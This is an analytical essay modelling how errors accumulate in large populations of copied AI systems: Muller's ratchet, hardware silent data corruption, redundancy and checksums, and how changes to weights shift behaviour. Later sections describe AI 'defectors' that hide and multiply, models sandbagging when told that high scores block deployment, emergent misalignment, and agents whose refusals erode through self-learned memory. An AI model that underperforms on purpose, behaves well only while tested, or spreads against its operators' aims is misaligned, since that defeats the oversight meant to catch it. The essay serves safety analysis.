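In the paper's example, which has a sequence of only 15 positions and a superiority of 1.43, the reduction in the error threshold is 36% for 100 individuals and 11% for 1,000. For a trillion copies and a twofold superiority, it is about three parts in a million. *Error threshold in finite populations* finds that the reduction is proportional to 1/N instead of 1/√N, but it is negligible for a trillion copies either way.

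The balance μ/|s| and the threshold ln(σ)/ε both describe errors that recur at a steady rate. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) argues that random mutation is a poor model for AI systems that design their own successors. The paper's model represents possible designs as an endlessly branching tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier design, so there is no reason to expect a steady state, and fitness might even fall over time. But if fitness has an upper bound and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of "locked" copies of itself, fitness converges to the highest reachable value. In a population that redesigns itself freely, the two formulas therefore cover only accidental changes.

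### Muller's ratchet

Many small errors can ruin a finite population even when its error rate is well below Eigen's threshold. The geneticist Hermann Muller, quoted in *Muller's ratchet in a near-critical regime* (2023), wrote in 1964 of an "irreversible ratchet mechanism" in species that do not recombine their genes. Selection can favor the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations, but it cannot produce anyone with fewer. The ratchet clicks when, by chance, none of these individuals leaves offspring free of new mutations, so the best remaining class has one more mutation than before.

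Let U be the average number of new harmful errors per copy per round, and suppose that each one reduces copying by |s|. In a very large population at balance, a copy carries U/|s| errors on average, and the number of copies with none is

n₀ = N·e^(−U/|s|)

Neher and Shraiman (2012), in *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet*, explain that the ratchet clicks often if n₀|s| is around 1 or less. If n₀|s| is much larger than 1, the wait between clicks grows exponentially with n₀|s|. They also found why earlier formulas were often wrong by a large factor. When the best class shrinks by chance, the population's average fitness falls only after a delay, and until then the best class gets no extra advantage to help it recover.

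Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026), in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, still consider an exact formula for the click rate out of reach, but their results suggest that the same quantity, n₀|s|, is important. They simulated 1,000 populations of 10,000 individuals with U = 0.04 and |s| = 0.01, which gives n₀|s| = 1.8. The ratchet clicked at least once within 2,000 generations in 942 of the populations.

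In the reference population, where each error lowers fitness by 1%, the change from safe to unsafe is abrupt. At U = 0.18, the expected wait for a single click is far longer than a trillion years. At U = 0.2, only about 2,000 of the trillion copies are free of errors, and Neher and Shraiman's formula gives very roughly one click per thousand years, or about a billion clicks in a trillion years.

For the trillion-parameter file, U = 0.2 is about 10^-14 harmful errors per bit, which is stricter than Eigen's limit with a twofold superiority. Errors that reduce copying less are more dangerous, because selection hardly affects them. If each error reduced copying by only one part in a million, U would have to stay below about 10^-5, or 6 × 10^-19 per bit.

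Recombination can stop the ratchet by putting together an undamaged file from two damaged ones. Schoenmeyr and Wilke (2001), in *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet*, found that the ratchet can also stop by itself, because each click leaves fewer places where an error can do much further damage. This would not help the makers much, because the population would already have lost a good deal by then. For AI copies, the simplest remedy is to keep one intact copy of the original file, which can undo any number of clicks.

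### Errors in the copying machinery

An intact file is of little use if the machines that read it have deteriorated. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) studies this problem in self-replicating spacecraft. Each probe would land on an asteroid, build copies of itself from local material and send them to other stars. The probes could fill the Galaxy in a few million years, so their absence from our solar system needs explaining.

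Kowald's explanation comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, the structures that build a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein, so faulty ribosomes can build faultier ones. In the same way, a probe's slightly inaccurate tools would build less accurate tools. Kowald stresses that this can happen without any bit changing in the probe's computers.

In Kowald's model, a probe of generation n has a functional status S = q^n, where 1 is perfect and q is the fraction that each generation retains. The time it takes to replicate is

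T = k/(S − S_d)

where S_d is the level at which replication fails and k sets the overall speed. Kowald chooses a 5% loss per generation (q = 0.95), failure at S_d = 0.1 and an initial replication time of 500 years. Since 0.95^45 is just under 0.1, the probes break down after about 45 generations. If each generation travels 5 light-years, the expansion stops at about 225 light-years. It slows long before that. At 1% of the speed of light, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take nearly four times as long.

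AI copies depend on machinery too, if machines make their chips and other machines make those machines. *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (Ellery, 2024) argues that error-correcting codes can reduce mutation in a probe's instructions to any desired level, which is a good answer to the worry that probes would evolve. But such codes would not be enough to protect the machinery, because a worn lathe may not follow even a perfect blueprint accurately. Worse machinery could also raise μ by making memory less reliable and checks less thorough.

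A constant loss in every generation makes collapse inevitable, but Kowald acknowledges that real machinery need not behave this way. In models of ribosomes, errors grow until protein production collapses if accuracy is below a critical level, but otherwise settle at a stable level, as they normally do in living cells. For example, if each generation of machines adds defects equal to 1% of its parts and inherits half of its parents' defects, the defect level rises towards 2% and stays there, because half of 2% plus 1% is 2%. If each generation inherited all of its parents' defects, the level would keep rising.

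Machines can correct inherited defects if they measure their work against something other than the tool that made it. In *What the Comments Taught Me* (Marinko, 2026), a commenter points out that people began with stones and bones and eventually built machines that could make more accurate machines. Marinko, a metallurgist, replies that each step relied on existing infrastructure and a whole planet's resources, which a lone probe would not have. Marinko also doubts that machines could use life's solution, which is to tolerate enormous error, discard most offspring and let selection keep the rest, because a probe has to build to exact specifications on a schedule. An established population of AI copies could correct defects more easily than a probe, since it could keep reference standards and scrap bad machines before they built others.

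Kowald accepts that stable probes are possible but argues that nobody would build them. Designers who live for a few thousand years at most would want results soon. Accuracy takes time because it requires more checks and means rejecting more parts, so the fastest design would be one whose errors eventually destroy it.

We can test this with Kowald's numbers. The error-prone probes take 29,000 years to reach 100 light-years because they slow down as they deteriorate. An accurate probe could take about 950 years to replicate, nearly twice the error-prone probe's initial 500, and still arrive at the same time. To keep up over the first 25 light-years, which the error-prone probes cover in about 5,300 years, it would have to replicate in about 560 years. Kowald's argument therefore works only if designers care about the first few stars and accuracy would make replication much slower. It also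 has to hold for every civilization, since one that built stable probes could fill the Galaxy.

The argument is weaker still for a population whose makers want it to last a trillion years. If it replaced its hardware every ten years, it would go through 10^11 generations of machinery. If each generation lost the same fraction of its function, that fraction would have to be less than about 2 × 10^-11 for function to stay above a tenth of its original level. That is an implausible standard for a factory, so these makers would need machinery whose accumulated errors level off.

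## How often do hardware faults change a copied AI?

Worn machinery makes bad chips, but even a good factory makes some chips that occasionally miscalculate or lose a bit. To estimate how much such faults add to the mutation rate, we can split μ into four factors:

**μ = f × m × h × d**

- f is the number of hardware faults per copy per round.
- m is the share of those faults that error correction misses.
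- h is the share of missed faults that change the heritable state.
- d is the share of heritable changes that produce a working defector.

Measurements from data centers give rough values for f, m and h. The value of d depends on how a changed weight affects an AI's behavior, so hardware data is not enough to determine it. Deliberate edits and faulty updates add to μ separately.

### Soft errors and defective chips

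Some faults leave the hardware undamaged. For example, a cosmic-ray particle can turn a 0 in memory into a 1, but the memory cell works normally again once new data overwrites it. Engineers call this a *soft error*. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes corruption from such temporary faults as comparatively rare on Earth, although it may matter more if companies build data centers in space.

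A defective chip has a lasting flaw, from manufacturing or wear, and may repeat its mistakes. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor core that always gave 0 as the whole-number part of 1.1^53, which is really 156, but calculated 1.1^52 correctly. The machine did not report the error, and unreported errors like this are called *silent data corruption*.

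Memory usually has an error-correcting code, which stores a few extra bits with each block of data. A common version can correct one flipped bit per block and detect two. Storage systems generally have similar checks, so *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats lasting damage to stored data as easier to detect than a passing mistake in a calculation. Arithmetic units mostly lack such protection because it is hard to add without slowing the chip down (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, *Veritas*, 2025). Memory therefore has a high f and a low m, while arithmetic units have a low f but an m close to 1.

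### How common are silent faults?

The best public figure for AI hardware comes from Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026). *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs (the chips that do most AI calculations) during 3.5 × 10^7 GPU-hours of monitored large language model training at ByteDance. That is about 5 × 10^-7 incidents per GPU-hour. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure in training.

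These faults had already escaped the GPUs' ordinary protection, so the figure is an estimate of f × m. If each copy in the reference population ran on one GPU, f × m would be about 1.2 × 10^-5 per daily round, and the population would have 12 million silent incidents a day. If copies needed eight GPUs each, there would be eight times as many incidents.

Figures from Meta suggest a similar rate. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's report that hardware failures occurred every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, and that 1.4% of those failures were silent corruption, or about 3 × 10^-7 silent corruptions per GPU-hour.

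Both rates may be too low, because nobody can count a silent fault until a check reveals it. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that standard tests miss more than 60% of such devices. When the researchers replayed the task that had exposed each GPU, some failed every time, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays. A test of a million replays would have about a 1% chance of catching a fault that rare.

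Hardware that works when new can also develop faults later. A quarter of the faults in Zheng and colleagues' study appeared in tests before deployment, but 40% appeared only after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

The best-known figure is that about one in 1,000 ordinary processors (CPUs) can silently corrupt data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied more than a million CPUs at Alibaba, and proteanTecs' *Outsmarting Silent Data Corruption* gives Alibaba's rate as 361 per million. These are counts of defective chips, so they cannot be compared directly with Lei and colleagues' rate. The computer scientist Dimitris Gizopoulos, writing for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, explains that a defective chip makes mistakes only when a program uses the faulty part while the defect is active.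 Two fleets with the same number of defective chips could therefore have very different numbers of incidents.

Counts of defective chips are also incomplete. Semiconductor Engineering (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford and Google tried a new way to detect defects on more than 3,000 CPU servers. The method found 39% more defective servers than the existing checks did in the same tests.

Raw memory errors are much more frequent than silent incidents. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) compares two large fleets. Ordinary DDR4 server memory averaged 0.07 errors per device per month, while HBM2, an older type of the stacked memory in AI chips, averaged 35. Some of the gap may come from differences in workload, and one permanent fault can produce many errors.

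The newer HBM3 memory corrects many errors internally, but uncorrectable memory errors still interrupted Meta's training of its Llama 3 model 72 times in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. That is about 3.4 × 10^-6 per GPU-hour, nearly seven times Lei and colleagues' rate. But the hardware detected these errors and the job stopped, so they are much less dangerous to a population of copies than undetected errors.

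Stronger error-correcting codes can reduce uncorrectable errors. *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (2024) gives a rate of 17 to 23 faults per billion device-hours that a basic code cannot correct. In the same analysis, the rate is zero with chipkill, a code that can repair the output of an entire failed memory chip.

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
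| 1 CPU in 1,000, or 361 per million | Defective chips |
| 18 in 3.5 × 10^7 GPU-hours | Silent incidents |
| 1.4% of hardware failures on 16,000 GPUs | Silent incidents |
| 72 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | Memory errors that the hardware detected but could not correct |
| 35 per HBM2 device per month | Memory errors before correction |
| 17 to 23 per billion device-hours (DDR4) | Memory faults that a basic code cannot correct |

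### Which faults do new copies inherit?

When an AI answers a question, it discards most of its intermediate results. A miscalculation may make the answer wrong, but it doesn't change the weights. If every new copy starts from the same saved file, h is zero.

If new copies instead inherit the weights that a running copy holds in memory, they also inherit any undetected errors in that memory. Lei and colleagues examined eight defective machines in detail and found that only one had faulty memory, while the other seven miscalculated. Based on this limited evidence, h is at most about one in eight, and f × m × h is about 1.5 × 10^-6 per copy per round. The reference population would then have about 1.5 million heritable changes a day.

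Copies that write notes for their successors could have a higher h, because a miscalculation might change a sentence that later copies read and believe. At the upper limit, h = 1, every silent incident is heritable.

For a variant with s = 10^-6, μ had to be below about 1.4 × 10^-21 to keep the expected number of successful variants below one over a trillion years. With 1.5 × 10^-6 heritable changes per copy per round, this means that d, the fraction of changes that produce a working defector, could be no more than about 10^-15. With only today's ordinary hardware protection, staying below the limit would depend almost entirely on d being that small, so a long-lived population would need further checks.

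### Faults during training

Because training repeatedly adjusts the weights, a hardware fault can introduce an error into them that every copy of the finished model inherits. Meta's 54-day run on 16,384 GPUs used about 21 million GPU-hours. In a run of that size, we would expect about 11 silent incidents at Lei and colleagues' rate, and six or seven based on Meta's own figures.

Many of these faults may do no lasting damage. Xia and colleagues tested this by corrupting the training of two small language models, each with fewer than 140 million parameters. In 1% of the training steps, they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers. They compared the models' loss (a measure of prediction error) with that of undamaged runs.

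The effects of the faults that caused the largest immediate jumps in loss mostly faded as training continued. The most persistent damage came from faults in the *queries* and *keys*, the numbers that determine how much attention a model gives to each earlier part of a text. These faults barely changed the loss at first, so an operator who watched only for sudden jumps could miss them.

Lasting hardware defects can also change a model without noticeably changing its loss. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), models trained on faulty machines had weights that drifted away from the correct ones, even though the loss stayed similar. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), permanent faults can also meaningfully change a model's later behavior. Neither result shows that a fault can give a model a coherent new goal, which is a much more specific change.

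A training fault, like a faulty update, would reach many copies at once, so Kimura's formula for a single new variant does not apply. It is better to count training faults per run instead of including them in μ, and to check the finished model before copying it.

### Redundancy and majority voting

The simplest protection against miscalculation is to have several machines perform the same step and to accept the majority's answer. Suppose that each machine is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Two or more out of three are wrong with probability

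3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is one in a million, this is 3 × 10^-12. The true risk is lower, because two faulty machines would often give different wrong answers and leave no majority.

Adding two machines reduces the chance of a wrong majority by a factor of at least 1/(4p), or 250,000 in this example. With nine machines, a computation of 10^20 steps has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of a wrong majority at any step. Fifteen machines, fewer than twice as many, keep the chance below one in 1,000 for a computation of 10^40 steps, which is 10^20 times as long.

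This is the basis of Forethought's argument that error correction remains feasible over very long periods. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write, citing work by John von Neumann and Nicholas Pippenger, that the hardware needed to keep the overall error rate constant grows in proportion to log(w), where w is the number of operations. The total number of operations then grows as w log(w) rather than w. Storage needs even less overhead, because good codes can make errors as rare as desired with only a constant factor of extra space.

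Machines can also check some calculations without repeating them. Lei and colleagues use a property of matrix multiplication, the main operation in large AI models. Suppose that a GPU multiplies matrices A and B to get C. If 1 stands for a column of ones, then C1 gives the sum of each row of C, and

C1 = (AB)1 = A(B1)

Computing the right-hand side, A(B1), takes much less work than multiplying A by B again. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full product takes 10^12 multiplications and A(B1) takes 10^8. If the two sides differ by more than rounding can explain, the system repeats the suspicious part of the calculation.

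Lei and colleagues ran this check on a sample of calculations and also compared the results of steps that training already performs twice. The two methods together slowed training by 0.86%. Other methods found one further case of silent corruption during the deployment. If the system missed only that case, f × m falls from 1.2 × 10^-5 to about 7 × 10^-7 per GPU per day, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out others.

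### Checksums

A copied file is easier to protect than a calculation, because the correct result is already known. A 256-bit hash, a kind of checksum, can take 2^256 values, so a random change to the file has a 2^-256 chance, or about 10^-77, of leaving the hash the same. The reference population makes about 4 × 10^26 copies in a trillion years. Even if every copy were damaged, the expected number that would still have the correct hash is about 3 × 10^-51.

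A shorter checksum misses more damaged copies. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random change in 4.3 billion. If one copying in a million damaged the file, about 85 billion damaged copies would pass the check over the trillion years.

A failed check need not stop a job, because the machine can try again. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied a system of 1,168 GPUs whose links use checksums to detect damaged data and then resend it. About a third of the jobs that met a link error still finished successfully, which the researchers attribute to this mechanism.

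A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone calculated the hash, so checking hashes would also help preserve any errors from training. Error correction cannot prevent the shifts in values that Forethought says new experiences might cause, because the hardware would be working correctly when those shifts happened.

### Do faults happen independently?

The voting calculation assumes that faults are independent, but real faults often aren't. For every incident they detected, Lei and colleagues could reproduce the fault on the same GPU. One GPU passed all the offline tests after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later. If Meta's faulty core computed 1.1^53 three times, it would produce the same wrong answer each time, and the vote would accept it. The votes therefore have to come from different devices.

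Operators can at least remove a device whose faults recur. As ByteDance replaced faulty GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second.

Memory errors also cluster. According to *Cerberus* (2026), errors in modern memory increasingly affect several neighboring bits at once, and lasting or intermittent faults increasingly overshadow soft errors. A single broken circuit can flip many bits together, so the chance of a multi-bit error can't be calculated by treating each flip as independent. If flips were independent, and each bit in a 64-bit block had a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping, the probability of two or more flipping together would be only about 2 × 10^-15, and a code that corrects one bit would almost always be enough.

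Forethought considers it fair to assume that small hardware errors are independent, but not larger disturbances, such as a meteor hitting a computer. It expects large disturbances to be rare and usually noticeable, and recommends keeping copies of important data in many places. This protects well against meteors and earthquakes but less well against faults in shared software, which can fail in many places without any visible accident. One of the alarms in Lei and colleagues' deployment came from a bug in the training software that wrote data to the wrong part of memory. If a bug like that affected every machine in the same way, they would all produce the same wrong result.

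Even a small chance of shared failure limits how much redundancy can help. Suppose that p is one in a million and that one fault in 1,000 affects every machine in the same way. The chance of a wrong majority among three machines is then about 3 × 10^-12 from independent faults and 10^-9 from shared ones. Adding machines reduces only the risk from independent faults. The log(w) argument still holds for those faults, but shared ones soon become the main risk.

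Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their system, which finds defective GPUs by comparing groups of machines that perform the same calculation. The comparison would miss an error that every group shared. They consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and independent, and they keep known good machines as a fallback. Their assumption is reasonable for individual defects, but a flaw in a chip's design would affect every chip of that type.

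The checker can also fail, which is a much greater risk than an accidental match between two hashes. Suppose that one copying in a million damages the file, and that a checker wrongly approves one damaged file in a million. The reference population would then gain one damaged copy a day. If three independent checkers all had to approve each file, it would gain about 365 damaged copies in a trillion years. With five, the expected number over the same period would be less than one billionth.

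But if all five ran the same program, and a bug made them all approve one damaged file in a billion, a damaged copy would get through about every three years, even if the operators added more checkers. Checkers with different hardware and separately written software would be less likely to share such a bug. Operators could also test for one by regularly giving the checkers deliberately damaged files, but someone would have to act on the results. In Cui and colleagues' study, one memory error persisted for 17 days because there was no monitoring to trigger a reset.

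## What does a change to the weights do to behavior and goals?

Biologists describe the effects of mutations with a *distribution of fitness effects*, which gives the shares of new mutations that harm an organism, help it or make no difference, and the size of those effects. In most organisms, nearly all mutations are harmful or close to neutral. For AI copies, the corresponding distribution determines d, the share of heritable changes that produce a working defector. A working defector needs a changed goal, but most experiments measure only whether the model still works.

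### What one flipped bit does

The effect of a flipped bit depends mostly on its place in the number. Models usually store each weight as a floating-point number, with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the digits. For a weight of 0.02 in the 16-bit format float16, flipping the last bit of the mantissa changes the value by less than 0.1%, while flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies it by 65,536, to about 1,311. In bfloat16, which has a longer exponent, the same exponent flip gives about 7 × 10^36.

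Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time in the weights or intermediate results of three open models and tested them on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any task. In one model, flipping the top exponent bit of an intermediate result cut accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84% to 63%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%. The top exponent bit accounts for practically all of the average loss, because a random flip hits it one time in sixteen, and 21 points divided by 16 is 1.3 points, the same as the measured loss for random flips.

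Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults into a GPU's instructions while six small models ran. A single fault crashed the run or changed the output in 21.7% of cases, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. Eight independent faults would give 1 − 0.783^8, or 85.9%, so the faults hardly reinforced or canceled each other.

A few weights matter far more than the rest. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) traces rare collapses of a small model, OPT-125M, to weights that multiply one unusually strong internal signal. That signal reaches about 6, while its neighbors typically stay within 0.2 of zero, so an error in one of those weights changes the output about 30 times as much as the same error in a weight that multiplies a neighboring signal. Huang and colleagues studied models that send each word to a few specialized "experts" and found that many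 memory faults do nothing because they hit experts not in use. But one error in the router, which chooses the experts and has less than 0.1% of the parameters, can severely degrade the model.

No general rule identifies the most sensitive layers. Huang and colleagues found the last three or four blocks of their models the most fragile, whereas Chai and colleagues found the first layer of one Llama model by far the most fragile. In *GoldenTransformer* (2025), mantissa flips significantly worsened GPT-2's predictions in only one of the ten layers tested. But *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that a single random exponent flip in the early blocks cut a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 6%.

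Freitas and Merkle expected random damage to break a designed machine, but in a neural network most single bit flips have no noticeable effect and a few wreck it. The closest result to a change in behavior comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that faults sometimes made a DeepSeek model answer in Chinese instead of English. The model remained fluent but switched from one learned habit to another. This suggests that damage is more likely to bring out a goal that a model already has some capacity for than to create a new one. However, the experiments scored tasks such as reasoning, mathematics and coding, and were not designed to find changed goals.

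### Faults that enter during training

A fault can last in more ways if it happens during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* describes tests that corrupted about one training step in ten, far more than real hardware would. Only bit flips in a number's exponent measurably raised the model's loss or produced invalid numbers. Faults in the backward pass, which calculates the *gradient* (the direction in which training should move the weights), caused almost all the damage to the loss. But in a closer test of the sensitive bits, the weights drifted away from those of an undamaged run in every case, even when the loss stayed normal.

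Xia and colleagues explain that gradients are vulnerable to bit flips because most are small numbers, whose exponents contain many zeros in the positions that most affect the number's size. Changing one of those zeros to a 1 enlarges the gradient, and the oversized value then enters the shared update. The reverse change does little harm because it shrinks the gradient.

The errors were milder on real faulty machines. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, the error in a single step was at most about 5% as large as the true gradient. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) mostly went well on these machines too, but on some the loss spiked, which in some cases ruined the weights. An operator would notice a ruined model, but drift in the weights that doesn't affect the average loss is harder to assess, because two models with the same average loss could still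 behave differently in rare situations.

### Random noise in every weight

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added increasingly strong random noise to all the weights, rather than flipping a bit in one. Test scores hardly changed until the noise reached a certain strength, then collapsed. The researchers call the region of stable scores a basin, and it is larger in larger models. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) had already introduced the term "safety basin" for the region in which a model keeps its safety training.

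Damage can leave a competent model without its trained-in restraint, at least in some models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a Mistral model's refusals of harmful requests failed under much less noise than its basic abilities did. A Llama and a Qwen model kept refusing under as much noise as their basic abilities could survive, and lost their coding ability sooner. If restraint were only a thin layer over a model's abilities, it should have failed first in those two models as well.

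Noise can also remove a strategy. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, studied models that deliberately underperform. When they told one model to answer science questions wrongly, the right amount of noise raised its score about tenfold. Without that instruction, noise raised the score by at most 3%. If loyalty is as fragile as this deliberate underperformance, noise could destroy it while leaving much of the model's ability intact. But a defector's plan to hide and multiply would probably be just as fragile.

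Tice and colleagues assumed that, with very rare exceptions, noise should never substantially improve a model that is already doing its best. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, show that this is wrong for large models. They made 500 randomly perturbed versions of each of several Qwen models and counted how many matched or beat the original:

| Test | 0.5 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
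|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 64% |
| Number puzzles (Countdown) | 8% | 60% |

This is very unlike organisms, in which it would be astonishing for so many large random changes to be beneficial or harmless. The figures include ties, though, and some gains are shallow. When Gan and Isola let the best 50 of 3,000 perturbed versions of a smaller model vote on answers, more of the improvement came from correct formatting than from better reasoning. The perturbed models also tended to improve at one task and get worse at others.

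A higher test score does not by itself produce more copies, but it would increase fitness if operators regularly made new copies from the models with the best scores. A perturbation that improved mathematics and weakened restraint would then spread because it raised the mathematics score. Gan and Isola also suggest that small changes to a trained model's weights may produce different personalities as well as different skills. That would raise d, although the result may not apply to hardware faults, because their noise changes every weight slightly and a typical fault changes very few.

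### Short, directed training

Training can change behavior with far less disturbance to the model than random noise causes. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on harmful examples for only ten steps, it refused far less often but kept its general, mathematical and coding abilities. They also cite earlier work in which ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. In a separate test, fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset raised GPT-3.5's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, so the change can happen without anyone intending it.

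*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) helps explain why so little training is enough. Gröger, Wen and Brbić kept 18 models' weights fixed and trained only one list of numbers per layer, which they added to the model's internal state for every input. This raised average accuracy on 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as a standard fine-tuning method that trains roughly 200 times as many numbers. Similar shifts could give a model a different persona or language. On their account, the model already has the capacity, and training only moves it into a state where it uses that capacity.

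The shift has to point in the right direction, though. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift consists of about 43,000 numbers. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about half a percent. Nearly all of the change from random noise is therefore irrelevant, whereas training calculates which direction to move in at every step.

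Refusal also seems to be fairly concentrated. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes transplanting weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training. Transplanting the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as transplanting the attention layers, which combine information from different positions. Adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusal, so the effect of one part depends on the others.

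The clearest case of a narrow change with broad effects is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The broad change did not appear when the training requests gave a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class. The training seems to have shifted something like the model's general character, which is much closer to a changed goal than anything in the bit-flip experiments.

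### Agents that change their own memory and tools

An agent's behavior can change even when its weights don't. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent with fixed weights summarized lessons from its past work and used them in later tasks. After three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%.

In another experiment, the researchers gave leading models records of past cases in which certain actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of test cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good feedback but went against the interests of users or the business, such as a service agent offering refunds nobody had asked for. The researchers wrote the records by hand to encourage such choices, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often this happens in normal use.

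Models trained on data they had generated also became less safe, and in a run of 200 training steps the decline was gradual. Agents that built their own tools created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious outside tools nearly 93% of the time. A shared tool could spread a change to many copies whose weights and memories are otherwise sound.

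### Does learning or hardware set the mutation rate?

The hardware figures gave at most about 1.5 × 10^-6 heritable changes per copy per round, if new copies inherit the weights in a running copy's memory. A copy that passes updated notes to its successor every day makes at least one heritable change per round, about 670,000 times as many. Hardware faults would therefore contribute more to μ than learned changes only if a fault were at least 670,000 times as likely as a learned change to produce a working defector.

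The evidence suggests that learned changes leave a copy competent but often alter its conduct, and that ordinary error correction does not catch them. When copies inherit what other copies have learned, learning almost certainly determines the mutation rate, μ. If every copy starts from the same saved file and inherits no notes or tools, the main risk comes from updates to that file.

We can't tell from this how large μ is. An agent that refuses fewer harmful requests is less safe, but it has not necessarily acquired a goal that helps it spread. Shao and colleagues' refund example is closer to showing such a goal, because an agent that learns to maximize its ratings could leave more copies if operators copy the highest-rated agents.

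### How to put a limit on d

Suppose that testers alter n copies in the way that faults would, examine each one and find no defectors. If the true share is d, the chance of this result is

(1 − d)^n ≈ e^(−dn)

It falls to 5% when dn = ln(20), or about 3. Zero cases in n trials therefore gives **d < 3/n** with 95% confidence.

Chen and colleagues use an exact version of this reasoning to conclude, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions leave a Qwen model's safety score intact at a certain noise level. A claim of that strength needs only 44 trials without a failure, because 0.9^44 is just under 1%. A long-lived population needs much stronger claims. For the hardware rate above, the limits are:

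| Trials without a defector | Upper limit on d | Possible new defectors per day in the reference population |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 × 10^-4 | 900 |
| 1 million | 3 × 10^-6 | 4.5 |
| 3 × 10^15 | 10^-15 | 1.5 × 10^-9 |

Only the last row is close to the level the reference population needs if defectors have an advantage of one in a million. The trials for that row would take nearly six billion GPU-years at one GPU-minute each. That is infeasible today, but the reference population could run them in about two days if each of its trillion copies tested one altered model a minute.

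Testers could try every possible one-bit flip instead of sampling. A trillion-parameter file has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so there are 1.6 × 10^13 such flips. If just one of them produced a working defector and all bits were equally likely to flip, d for single flips would be 6 × 10^-14, about 60 times too high. Testing every flip would take about 200 times fewer trials than the last row of the table requires, and it would be the audit of likely point mutations that Yudkowsky asked for. It would miss flips that are harmless alone but harmful together. There are about 10^26 pairs of bits, and the whole population would need about 240 million years to test them all.

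Learned changes are harder to bound. If each copy undergoes one per round, d itself would have to be below about 1.4 × 10^-21. Showing this would take 2 × 10^21 clean trials, or about 4,000 years of work for the whole population. The trials would also have to resemble the experiences that future copies will have, and nobody can sample those in advance.

All these limits assume that the test recognizes every defector. If it recognizes only a share c of them, the limit becomes 3/(cn), and c could be very small for a capable defector that behaves well during testing. Tice and colleagues saw a simple form of this problem when Mistral Large was given a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well on a mathematics test. Nobody had told it to underperform, but its score fell, and adding noise to its weights raised it again.

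## How many copies count for evolution?

A changed weight matters to evolution only if later copies inherit it, and many running copies have no successors. Population geneticists account for this with the effective population size, Ne. Most of the examples so far set Ne equal to the head count, 10^12, but the true value can be far lower. It is lower when a few copies supply most of the next round, when the population was once small, or when one lineage after another takes over.

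### Unequal numbers of successors

Suppose that N new copies replace N old ones, and let σ² be the variance in the number of successors per old copy. A copy with k successors is the source of k(k − 1) of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of new copies. The average k is 1, so the average of k(k − 1) is σ², and two randomly chosen new copies share a source with probability σ²/(N − 1). In an idealized population, where every new copy has a randomly chosen source, that probability is 1/Ne. Setting the two equal gives the formula that Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, use for a population of constant size:

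**Ne = (N − 1)/σ²**

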